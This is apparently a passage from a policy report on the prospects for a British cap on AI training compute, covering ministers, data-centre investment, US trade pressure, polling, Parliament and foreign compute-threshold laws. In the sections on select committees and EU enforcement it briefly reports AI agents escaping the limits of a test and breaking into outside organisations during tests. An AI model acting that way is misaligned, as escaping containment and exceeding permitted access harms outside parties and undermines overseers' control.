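Byrne's argument answers the claim that one country cannot legislate, but a foreign company can still refuse the terms and leave the UK market. Most companies would probably accept a short test, particularly if it resembled one they already had to pass elsewhere. A compute cap low enough to matter would exclude some of the best models, and their developers could do nothing to make those models comply. The argument therefore supports compulsory testing well, but it is much weaker support for a cap on the compute used to train models sold to British customers.

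### How far ministers are from a cap

Ministers did not mention a compute cap in their main statements of late 2026, including Burnham's four principles and Narayan's written statement of October. They or their officials may have discussed the idea elsewhere, in Parliament or in private. Narayan did say that Britain lacked the data centres for superintelligence, but he was describing a shortage and did not propose a legal limit.

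In February 2024 Sunak's government suggested a training compute threshold as one possible way to decide which developers any future duties should cover. In his October statement, Narayan also promised to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify what developers say about their systems. Such technology might one day help inspectors enforce an international cap on compute, though he did not mention that use.

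A government that will not require a test is very unlikely to forbid training, which is a much stricter measure. Reynolds's fear of losing access would apply more strongly to a British ban on selling models above a certain size, and his point about acting alone would apply to any British cap meant to slow the race.

Burnham's objections are to Britain acting alone, so they do not rule out a cap that the United States and China also accept. He has chosen the G20, which includes both countries, as the place to negotiate on AI, but he has not asked them to limit training compute.

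## Investment plans and reliance on American technology

While Burnham seeks an international agreement on AI, his government is also trying to bring more large computers to Britain, mostly with private money and often with American partners. A cap on training would work against that policy. The damage would depend on what companies have built and what they intend to use it for. By late 2026 they had built very little of what they had announced.

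### The public computing programme

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government accepted in January 2025, set the twentyfold target for public computing by 2030. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) followed in July with up to £2 billion in funding. More than £1 billion of that is for the AI Research Resource, the group of public machines that began with Isambard-AI and Dawn. Up to £750 million is for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due to start work in 2027.

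Much of this money has yet to be spent. Under the roadmap, annual investment in the Research Resource would rise gradually and pass £300 million only in 2029. The UK government's January 2026 progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), listed 38 of the plan's 50 actions as complete. On computing, it reported that Isambard-AI was running, that £250 million was earmarked for renting cloud capacity, and that a sixfold expansion was planned at Cambridge. According to CMS (2026), the expansion costs £36 million.

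The government's target is 420 "AI exaFLOPS", up from 21 in 2025. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. The government's unit appears to count low-precision operations at the chips' top speed, since Isambard-AI reaches only about 5.4 exaFLOPS in 16-bit format. The target is equivalent to roughly twenty Isambard-AIs. If one project used all of them for 90 days at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, it could reach about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

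By 2030 the public machines could in theory do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in just under four weeks if they were used for nothing else. That is unlikely, because the roadmap spreads the capacity over several machines and cloud services and divides it between training and inference (running finished models). A cap of 10^26 would therefore barely restrict the programme. A cap of 10^25 would restrict it more, because a project with a tenth of the capacity would reach it in about a month.

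A cap would conflict more sharply with the government's ambitions. The roadmap calls for Britain to "play its role at the frontier of AI". In a November 2025 written statement published by UK Parliament, ministers called being "an AI maker, rather than an AI taker" a critical goal. They have also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British AI companies. If one of those companies succeeded, it might eventually want to train a model above the cap, and the minister would have to explain why the state had funded its growth and then stopped it from training the model.

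### The AI Growth Zones

An AI Growth Zone is an area where the government helps developers build very large data centres. A zone must be able to support more than 500 megawatts, and data centres there get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*, House of Commons Library briefing). The five zones are Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

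The government's progress report says the zones have generated £28.2 billion of investment. At least one such figure did not represent committed money. When ministers announced the North East zone in September 2025, they said it was set to attract up to £20 billion. A freedom of information request by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption found that this was an official estimate of what it would cost to make use of the site's electricity supply, and that no investor had committed the money. Ten large data centres there already had planning permission, and no others were planned. EuropeanPowell (2026) describes these findings in *Zoned by the Applicants* and discloses having advised the group on its report.

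Culham, the first AI Growth Zone, shows how far the plans are from completion. In March 2026 the government announced Sunrise, a £45 million supercomputer for fusion research there. It was expected to be working from October, according to Culham Campus' *£45 million ‘Sunrise’ AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* (2026). Sunrise draws 1.4 megawatts, less than 0.3% of the 500 megawatts that a zone is supposed to support. In August, the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) reported that investment, along with a Scottish base for the computer maker Dell.

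If developers carried out the plans, a single zone could be used to exceed any of the caps that campaigners have proposed, although its owners might never use it that way. A written statement from January 2026, also published by UK Parliament, says the Lanarkshire site could power up to 500 megawatts of computing, enough for between 350,000 and 500,000 H100s, depending on how much power goes to cooling. Working together on one model, those chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in two to three months.

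### What the private sites are for

Stargate UK was the best-known private project. OpenAI planned it with Nvidia and with Nscale, a British data-centre company that Nvidia has backed. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports a plan for 8,000 AI chips in north-east England, which could grow to 31,000. One site was Cobalt Park, a campus owned by Stellium Data Centers. According to Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*, the project was partly meant to provide "sovereign compute", which lets British organisations process sensitive data without sending it abroad. Such processing mostly involves running models rather than training them.

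If each chip were as fast as an H100, the first 8,000 could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and all 31,000 could perform just under 10^26. Nvidia's newer chips are more than twice as fast. A cap of 10^25 would have stopped OpenAI from using even the first 8,000 chips for a long training run, but it would not have affected the work the company said it wanted to do there.

OpenAI paused the project in April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The Next Web says the regulation concerned AI and copyright. Narayan told an MP that energy pricing and regulation had not changed since the government announced the zone, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). Bloomberg also suggests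 that OpenAI paused the project because it was cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public. The pause is some evidence that investors care about British rules, but the influence of those rules is hard to separate from that of the company's own finances.

Nscale's £2 billion site at Loughton in Essex, first promised for 2026 and then for 2027, has lost its only announced customer. Microsoft had agreed to rent computing capacity there but confirmed in October 2026 that it had pulled out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Microsoft would not comment, and that Nscale had learned the site would not have enough power until the 2030s. Nscale told Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton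 AI data centre*, that it remained committed to the project.

The largest site by value is a £10 billion campus near Blyth in Northumberland, with room for up to ten data centres. The draft encyclopedia article *AI Growth Zones* names the developer as QTS, which belongs to the American investment firm Blackstone. QTS rents its buildings to other companies, so whether anyone trains models at Blyth will depend on its tenants.

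No company appears to have publicly reserved a British site for training a frontier model, so a cap on training in the UK would leave the known plans lawful. It would, however, prevent data-centre owners from renting to developers for very large training runs. Owners still looking for tenants have the most reason to worry. *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reports an analysis by the research group Science Works, which found that over two-fifths of Britain's planned data-centre capacity has no announced tenant.

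That option is probably not worth much, though. A bank may want its AI to run in Britain for legal reasons, or because customers notice delays. No customers are waiting for answers during a training run, so a developer can do it wherever power is cheaper and more plentiful than in Britain.

### Electricity already limits training

Britain's data centres have a total capacity of about 2 gigawatts, and the government thinks the country will need around 6 by 2030. In September 2026 the construction-data firm Barbour ABI counted 173 announced projects totalling over 14 gigawatts, according to ServerNews' *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* (2026). But Science Works found that only 13% of planned capacity was under construction. If the same share held for Barbour ABI's list, which may include different projects, about 1.8 gigawatts would be under construction, less than half of the 4 gigawatts the government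 thinks Britain needs to add.

The main obstacle is the electricity grid. Clark and colleagues write that a data centre can wait years for permission to connect to it. Data centres already running have electrical problems too. Hale (2026), in *New report finds nearly all UK data centre operators report electrical disruption*, describes energy as a major bottleneck for the industry.

The price of electricity is the other obstacle. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. The hypothetical London company's 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts with cooling. That electricity would cost about $74 million a year in the United States, at $60 a megawatt-hour, and nearly $300 million in Britain. The extra cost each year would be about 7% of the roughly $3 billion spent on the chips. A rich developer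 could afford that, but it could not wait until the 2030s for power while its rivals trained their next models.

A shortage of power already limits how much AI training can happen in Britain, even without a law on frontier AI. The limit is crude because, like a limit on chips, it holds back the use of AI as well as its training, and because the owner of a site can train anything there once the site is connected to the grid.

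The government is trying to remove this limit. In his October 2026 Budget the chancellor, John Healey, announced a voluntary Data Centre Covenant. Developers of "strategic" projects who meet tests on local jobs, investment and the environment will get help connecting to the grid faster. A few "exceptionally strategic" projects may generate their own power on site, for instance with gas turbines, while they wait for a connection. Before taking office, Burnham suggested he would give up his predecessor's boosterism about technology, but in November his growth minister said data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

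The delays at Loughton weaken the common objection that a domestic cap would drive away investment. If power shortages alone can hold up a £2 billion site, the absence of a cap is not enough to secure such investment.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, and American companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the deal as an informal memorandum of understanding. The two governments said they would work together on AI research, nuclear energy and quantum technology. They also said they would promote exports of data centres and AI models, align their AI policies and develop standards jointly.

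A memorandum of this kind is not legally binding. A British cap would be hard to reconcile with the promise to align policies, but Washington could not take Britain to a tribunal for breaking that promise. It could only withdraw its cooperation, which it had already done within months of the deal because of trade disputes over Britain's digital services tax, online safety law and rules on American farm products. Talks restarted in February 2026, but by late October the two sides had still not settled the tax or the online safety rules.

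The tax gives a good idea of what Washington objects to. It takes 2% of what search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and £25 million in the UK. The law doesn't mention nationality, but the Trump administration says digital taxes discriminate against American companies and has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce them. In August 2026 Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax.

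A limit on the sale of models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP would face the same complaint. It would apply to every developer, but most of those it excluded would be American. A cap only on training within Britain would be easier to defend, because it would bind British and American companies equally and would not keep any American product off the market. American investors in British data centres might still object.

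### Would trade pressure stop a British law?

Some evidence suggests that the threat of American retaliation affects British policy before ministers make a proposal. Shortly before Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Since 2025 the White House has had a formal policy of investigating foreign rules it considers discriminatory and imposing tariffs in response.

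The American government has also shown that it can directly restrict Britain's access to models. It asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release, and later reversed the request, according to an October report in the Telegraph (carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). This explains why Narayan's officials had to negotiate with the American government to keep AISI's access. The episode is stronger evidence of British dependence than anything in the trade talks, and it concerned voluntary testing, which places very little burden on American companies.

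But American pressure has not always worked. Trump's first administration threatened tariffs over the digital services tax in 2020, and Starmer's government later came close to cutting the tax in exchange for lower tariffs. Britain still has both the tax and the Online Safety Act. In October 2026, with the trade talks unfinished, ministers proposed their clause on inspecting foreign AI companies, which suggests that the talks did not rule out all British regulation of American developers.

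The more a British rule would cost American companies, the more trade pressure Britain would probably face over it. An inspection power would cost them fairly little. Losing the British market for their best models would cost them much more, and Washington would probably respond. There is no public sign that American negotiators have asked Britain to rule out a compute cap, but they have had no reason to, because no British minister has proposed one.

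Britain also keeps adding to what it could lose in a dispute with the United States. Under a defence partnership announced in September, the two countries' military AI offices will develop systems that can work together, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, found that American technology companies are taking over the data-centre sector. If a cap made these companies leave, Britain would lose computers that run its services as well as any that might train a model.

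### Industry's case, and the market for testing

The data-centre industry argues that investment can easily move abroad. *'Everything else will go where it is easier to build'* (Hale, 2026) sets out the industry's warning that Britain is falling behind the rest of Europe while demand soars. A compute cap would give companies another reason to build elsewhere, and investors might take it as a sign of stricter rules to come.

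Demand for AI sites in Britain is less certain than demand for data centres generally, which may be soaring. Alexander found that much of the existing capacity is unused, and Will Stone, who contributed to the Science Works analysis, said that "demand for UK compute might be low too". The promised benefits are also modest relative to the investment. Clark and colleagues report that the £10 billion Blyth campus should create 400 permanent on-site jobs, or one for every £25 million.

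Companies have had plenty of chances to make their case to ministers. Businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026), as reported by EuropeanPowell. Their public requests are mostly practical. The Sovereign AI Leadership taskforce, for example, wants councils to keep more of the business rates that data centres pay, according to EconoTimes' *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts* (2026). If developers thought a cap on training compute was likely, they would presumably spend more time opposing it.

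The rival view is that Britain can earn more from checking AI than from training it. In its 2024 position paper, the Tony Blair Institute argued that well-designed regulation can attract investment in infrastructure and make the public more willing to use AI. It wanted developers to pay for most safety checks through a market of independent testers, while AISI developed the standards. The government could start that market by promising to buy the testers' services. Britain has the beginnings of this industry in AISI, which received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and in a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. However, the government's fund for new testing methods is worth £11 million, compared with up to £2 billion for computers.

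This is a good argument for compulsory testing, because a law requiring every major model to pass an independent test would create customers for British testers. The argument does not extend to a cap, since a training run that nobody may start produces nothing to test. According to the same paper, the limited risks of the models available in 2024 did not justify a restrictive approach, though models have become far more dangerous since. A licensing scheme would suit the testers better than a cap, because applicants would need someone to check their safety plans and count their compute. If other countries adopted similar limits, British firms could sell them the same service.

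## Opinion polls, parliamentarians and forecasts

Hardly anyone in British politics has asked for a cap on training compute, so companies have had little reason to lobby against one. But many voters and some parliamentarians want tougher rules for AI developers, and if enough of them pressed for a cap, ministers might have to reconsider.

### ControlAI's poll

The figures most favourable to supporters of a cap come from a poll that ControlAI commissioned. YouGov questioned 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) paraphrases the questions instead of quoting them. In *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, Perrigo (2025) describes the most popular measure as a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

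| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove safety before release | 87% |
| AISI must test advanced models | 82% |
| Monitoring of large compute clusters | 76% |
| Ban on AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| AISI becomes a regulator | 74% |
| Licences for AI development | 71% |
| Ban on AI that can improve itself | 63% |
| Ban on AI smarter than humans | 60% |

The sampling error for a poll of this size is about two percentage points, so the 27-point gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by sampling error. People liked checks more than prohibitions. Only one of these measures mentions compute, and it would have the government monitor large clusters, not limit them. A register of chips would satisfy someone who supported that measure. Licensing is closer to a cap with a permit system, but a person could support it while expecting the regulator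 to grant nearly all licences.

According to ControlAI, 73% also favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". The phrase could mean stopping the work or only slowing it down. Someone who wants it slowed might be content with measures other than a cap, such as a mandatory three-month test, liability for any harm, or a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one. The 73% is therefore good evidence that the aim of a cap is popular, but weak evidence that people want a cap.

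The poll also compared the current approach with a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers", wording that favours the framework. People could answer very differently if the question mentioned the risk of losing access to the best models, or asked whether Britain should act if the United States and China did not.

### Other surveys

In an older poll by the research company Public First (2024), only 21% of UK adults thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying. Most people supported making AI companies legally liable and requiring them to disclose details of their models and training. But a ban on new AI research was the only policy in the poll that more people called a bad idea than a good one.

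A compute cap falls somewhere between stopping superintelligence, which most people would probably welcome, and banning research, which they seem to dislike. It would forbid some research, but mainly the kind that only very rich companies can afford. Its popularity would probably depend on which of the two the public saw it as closer to. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be easier for opponents to present as a ban on research than a limit of 10^27, because it could apply to university projects.

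The independent surveys of 2026 have mostly covered people's worries rather than particular laws. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over for King's College London between 16 and 22 April. Seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created (*Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, 2026). Some of them might support a cap in the hope of protecting jobs, but it would protect few of the jobs that existing models can do, because those models would stay in use.

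Worries like these can also lead to calls for promoting AI rather than restricting it. The Tony Blair Institute surveyed more than 3,700 adults in 2025 and found that 38% saw AI as a risk to the economy, while 20% saw it as an opportunity. The institute concluded that the government should do more to convince people of the technology's benefits (Milmo, 2025, *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank*).

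People do not trust the companies much either. In ControlAI's poll, only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov has also asked single questions that no campaign sponsored. On 10 September 2026 it asked whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (YouGov, 2026). Two weeks later, it asked how much confidence people had in AI companies to control their models and "prevent them from being used to hack confidential data" (YouGov, 2026).

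Answers to questions like these could help a minister judge how alarmed the public is, but they would not help much in choosing between a test, a licence and a cap. *What does the public think about AI*, a guide to such research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that attitudes have many sides and that AI is a shifting concept. One respondent may have a chatbot in mind and another a system that could defeat an army.

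A pollster measuring support for a cap would have to describe it, and could ask whether the law should forbid companies to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power, even if some new models never became available in Britain. Half the sample could get a version in which other countries adopted the same limit. The difference between the two groups would show how much the public cares about Britain acting alone, which is the government's main objection.

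### The letter of 11 September

More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter to Burnham, dated three days after Sobel presented his bill. They asked him to support the bill's ban on superintelligence and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan reports that they wanted the government to build "a coalition of the willing", which suggests that some of them would not wait for every major power to join.

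The signatories were an unusually broad group, from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party (SNP), among others. Fifteen were former ministers. Stan names Labour's John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, the former first minister of Northern Ireland Arlene Foster, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Of those five, only McDonnell is an MP. The others sit in the Lords, which can delay most government bills but cannot make the Commons pass a law.

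Even if all 70 had been MPs, they would have made up about 11% of the 650 in the Commons, short of the 326 needed for a majority of the whole House. They would also have been too few to force a vote on a private member's bill on a Friday, which takes 100 MPs.

The campaign has nevertheless grown quickly. In February 2025 Perrigo reported that 16 lawmakers had signed an earlier ControlAI statement calling for binding rules on superintelligent systems, a milder request than a ban. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that only about three of the group's employees, who began with no contacts in the UK Parliament, directly lobbied it in 2025 and early 2026. A small team can win signatures fairly easily if few people are lobbying on the other side. Some signatories might withdraw their support if a cap were seriously proposed and companies began to warn MPs about lost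 investment in their constituencies.

The AI minister, Narayan, has noticed the change of mood. In October, Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and said the government needed to find a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

### Debates in Parliament

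MPs and peers have debated the risks of advanced AI several times. In December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs cannot vote. Another MP asked whether the government's promised bill would require tests of frontier models before release (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked ministers whether they planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

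The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake then took the subject to the main Commons chamber. The Welsh press gives two dates for his debate. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced it for the evening of 26 October. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced it for Thursday 19 November and called it the chamber's first on regulating advanced AI. Most likely, the debate did not go ahead in October and Lake led it in November instead.

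According to Davies, Lake planned to ask the government to restrict the development of "runaway machine intelligence", introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems and lead international cooperation through the G20. A compute cap would be one way to restrict development, but the preview does not mention one. The November debate was in time set aside for backbenchers, who can use it to put pressure on ministers, but even a successful motion does not change the law.

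Select committees can press ministers for answers more persistently. A week before the letter to Burnham, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair asked whether voluntary commitments were enough or whether the government was considering statutory duties. Such duties could include reporting training compute, a much smaller step than capping it.

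### Where the parties stand

The parties have not divided over a cap on training compute. Several Labour politicians want the government to go further than it has. The MP Dawn Butler, who chairs Labour's group of London MPs, wrote an article titled *It's Time the Law Caught Up With AI* (Butler, 2026). Des Browne, a Labour peer and former defence secretary, wants superintelligence prohibited. He argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree to this, since no state gains from a technology that nobody can control (Browne, 2026).

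In government, the Conservatives avoided new AI laws, and their 2024 manifesto promised more than £1.5 billion for large computing clusters. In a Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker who praised the last Conservative government's legacy wanted to strengthen AISI "in a way that does not impede growth". But some Conservatives also signed the September letter, and Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, called for an AI bill.

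In their 2024 manifesto, the Liberal Democrats promised a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors, and the Greens promised a precautionary approach in line with Europe's. Both would probably accept stricter rules for frontier developers than Britain has now. A precautionary approach could include a cap on training compute, but following Europe would not require one.

Some SNP politicians signed the letter, which is the clearest evidence of the party's position, but they signed as individuals and did not commit the party. Reform UK's position is harder to judge. It has promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which suggests that it would be wary of another large law regulating technology companies. Its voters may see things differently. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults, describes a group of Reform-leaning voters who have strong views on children's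 safety and national sovereignty, and whom policy campaigners may be failing to reach. A party seeking their votes could present control of foreign AI companies as a matter of sovereignty.

Labour won 411 seats in 2024. On that result, a cap would need the support of about 90 Labour MPs to pass against the government's wishes, even if every opposition MP who takes part in votes backed it. The opposition parties are far from united on the subject, so more Labour MPs would be needed.

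Labour MPs could change the government's policy on compute limits without winning a vote. In June 2025 more than 120 of them signed an amendment to stop cuts to disability benefits, and within days ministers gave up most of the cuts to avoid a defeat. Those MPs had constituents who stood to lose money, but far fewer people would write to their MP about the size of AI training runs unless an accident made the danger seem much more immediate.

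### Forecasts

Observers judge a UK cap unlikely based on their knowledge of Parliament and what ministers have said, not on a measured probability. Pinsent Masons, for example, says private members' bills very rarely become law.

Fewer than 1% of Ten Minute Rule bills become law, which is the nearest thing to a measured probability. Even this is probably too high for a cap, because the bills that succeed are usually uncontroversial and have the government's support. The figure does not apply to bills that ministers introduce. Such a bill would almost certainly pass, so the chance of a cap is roughly the chance that a government decides it wants one.

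That is much harder to estimate, because no past government has faced the same choice and ministers' views on AI have changed a lot in a year. Breese describes a government still struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

A forecaster would also need a precise question, such as whether an Act forbidding AI training above a stated number of FLOP will receive royal assent before 2030. Under that wording, ControlAI's proposed licences might not count, and a reporting threshold would not. An Act that waited for the United States and China before taking effect would count, even if it never stopped a training run. Forecasters who agree about what the government will do could therefore give very different probabilities if they define a limit differently.

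## Foreign laws that use compute to decide who is regulated

Other governments have put compute thresholds into law, but so far none has capped training compute. The US government withdrew the one rule that restricted compute itself, a quota on chip exports, after four months, before companies had to comply with most of it. Drafters of a British cap could use these laws to help define terms and count compute, but not to learn what happens when a government tells a developer to stop.

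| Law | Figure | Effect of exceeding it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish safety reports, report incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Assess and reduce risks | In force |
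| US executive order | 10^26 operations | Report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | About 50,000 H100s per country | No more chips without special permission | Rescinded in May 2025 |

### The European presumption

The EU's strictest duties for AI models apply to those with "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to judge early, *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. It also requires the European Commission to change the figure when better algorithms or chips make that necessary, and *Recital 111* calls it "an initial threshold". But the EU left the figure unchanged when it amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A British minister with the power to revise a compute cap might also leave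 it unchanged.

The EU's compute total starts with the large training run that gives a model its general abilities and includes the same developer's later training, even after release. Under the European Commission's guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its number format. A developer that merges several models adds up the compute that went into each.

Britain could copy most of this method, but a cap would need to give it a firmer legal basis. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively. A company prosecuted for exceeding a British cap would challenge every doubtful item in the count, so Parliament would have to set out the method in a British Act or in regulations. The EU also relies on developers' own estimates. An EU research report, *Collection of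 External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses the problem of checking those estimates and finding undeclared training runs.

A cap would also need a different rule from the EU's for companies that build on someone else's model. The Commission normally treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose a British firm downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the firm added only 22% of the original's compute, so in the EU it would normally not have a provider's duties. Under a British cap of 10^25, the same rule would let companies exceed the limit by each adding compute to a model that another had trained.

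A cap would also have to make developers get approval before training, which the EU's rules do not. *Article 52* of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will pass the compute threshold, and the developer can start training without waiting for a reply. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about two days, so the run could be over before the notice was due.

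### Arguing that a model is an exception

A developer above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or that the model presents no systemic risk for some other reason specific to it. The developer can use test scores and forecasts as evidence but not safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still has the underlying risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only if it tells the developer that it agrees.

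The standard for what counts as advanced rises as the industry's models improve. In 2023, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about as much compute as GPT-4, and its developer would have struggled to argue that it was not advanced. In late 2026 the same developer would have a fairly good case. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

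This procedure would be a useful starting point for a cap with permits, since a regulator would need some way to approve harmless models, such as those that forecast the weather. But delay would cost developers much more under a cap. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, which is tolerable when the developer can keep working. A developer waiting for a permit could have to leave its chips idle. If 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion and last four years, each idle month wastes about $60 million. A British permit system would need a firm timetable and enough staff to keep to it.

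### Powers over a model, and how the EU has used them

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and then request measures. An evaluation can include access to source code, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The measures listed in *Article 93* of the Commission's online text include reducing a serious risk, restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it from the market and recalling it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

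None of these powers explicitly lets the Commission stop training. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to a model that customers can already get. The closest the Act comes to a cap is letting a developer offer commitments during talks, which the Commission can then make binding. In principle, a developer could volunteer to limit its next training run, but the limit would bind only that company, and no developer is known to have offered one.

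The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The requests went to over 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model so far.

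The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may settle how much of the development process the EU AI Act covers. Both companies' AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

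Lawyers quoted there argue that such tests are outside the Act. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, saying that a model's life begins with its main training run and that its developer must manage systemic risks from then on. The wording of the definition supports the lawyers, but the Commission can reply that a duty to notify before training ends makes little sense if the Act ignores unreleased models.

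Even the Commission's reading may not cover a model that never reaches the European market. A company could train a 10^27 FLOP model in California solely to speed up its own research, and it might have no obligations under EU law. British drafters could not make a cap depend on market release, because a cap has to apply before anyone knows whether the model will go on sale.

The EU unit that evaluates the models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. The AI Office can manage with few people partly because it prefers technical discussions with developers and uses formal powers only when those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A regulator that had to approve training runs would have to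 decide difficult cases before the runs began.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law by changing the type of number its chips use. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute.

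That definition would suit a cap better than the EU's, because it applies when a company trains a model or intends to, rather than when it sells one. Like the EU's, it deals poorly with models that more than one company has trained. The company must itself use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a firm that adds a modest amount of training to another company's very large model is not a frontier developer.

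SB 53 places extra duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

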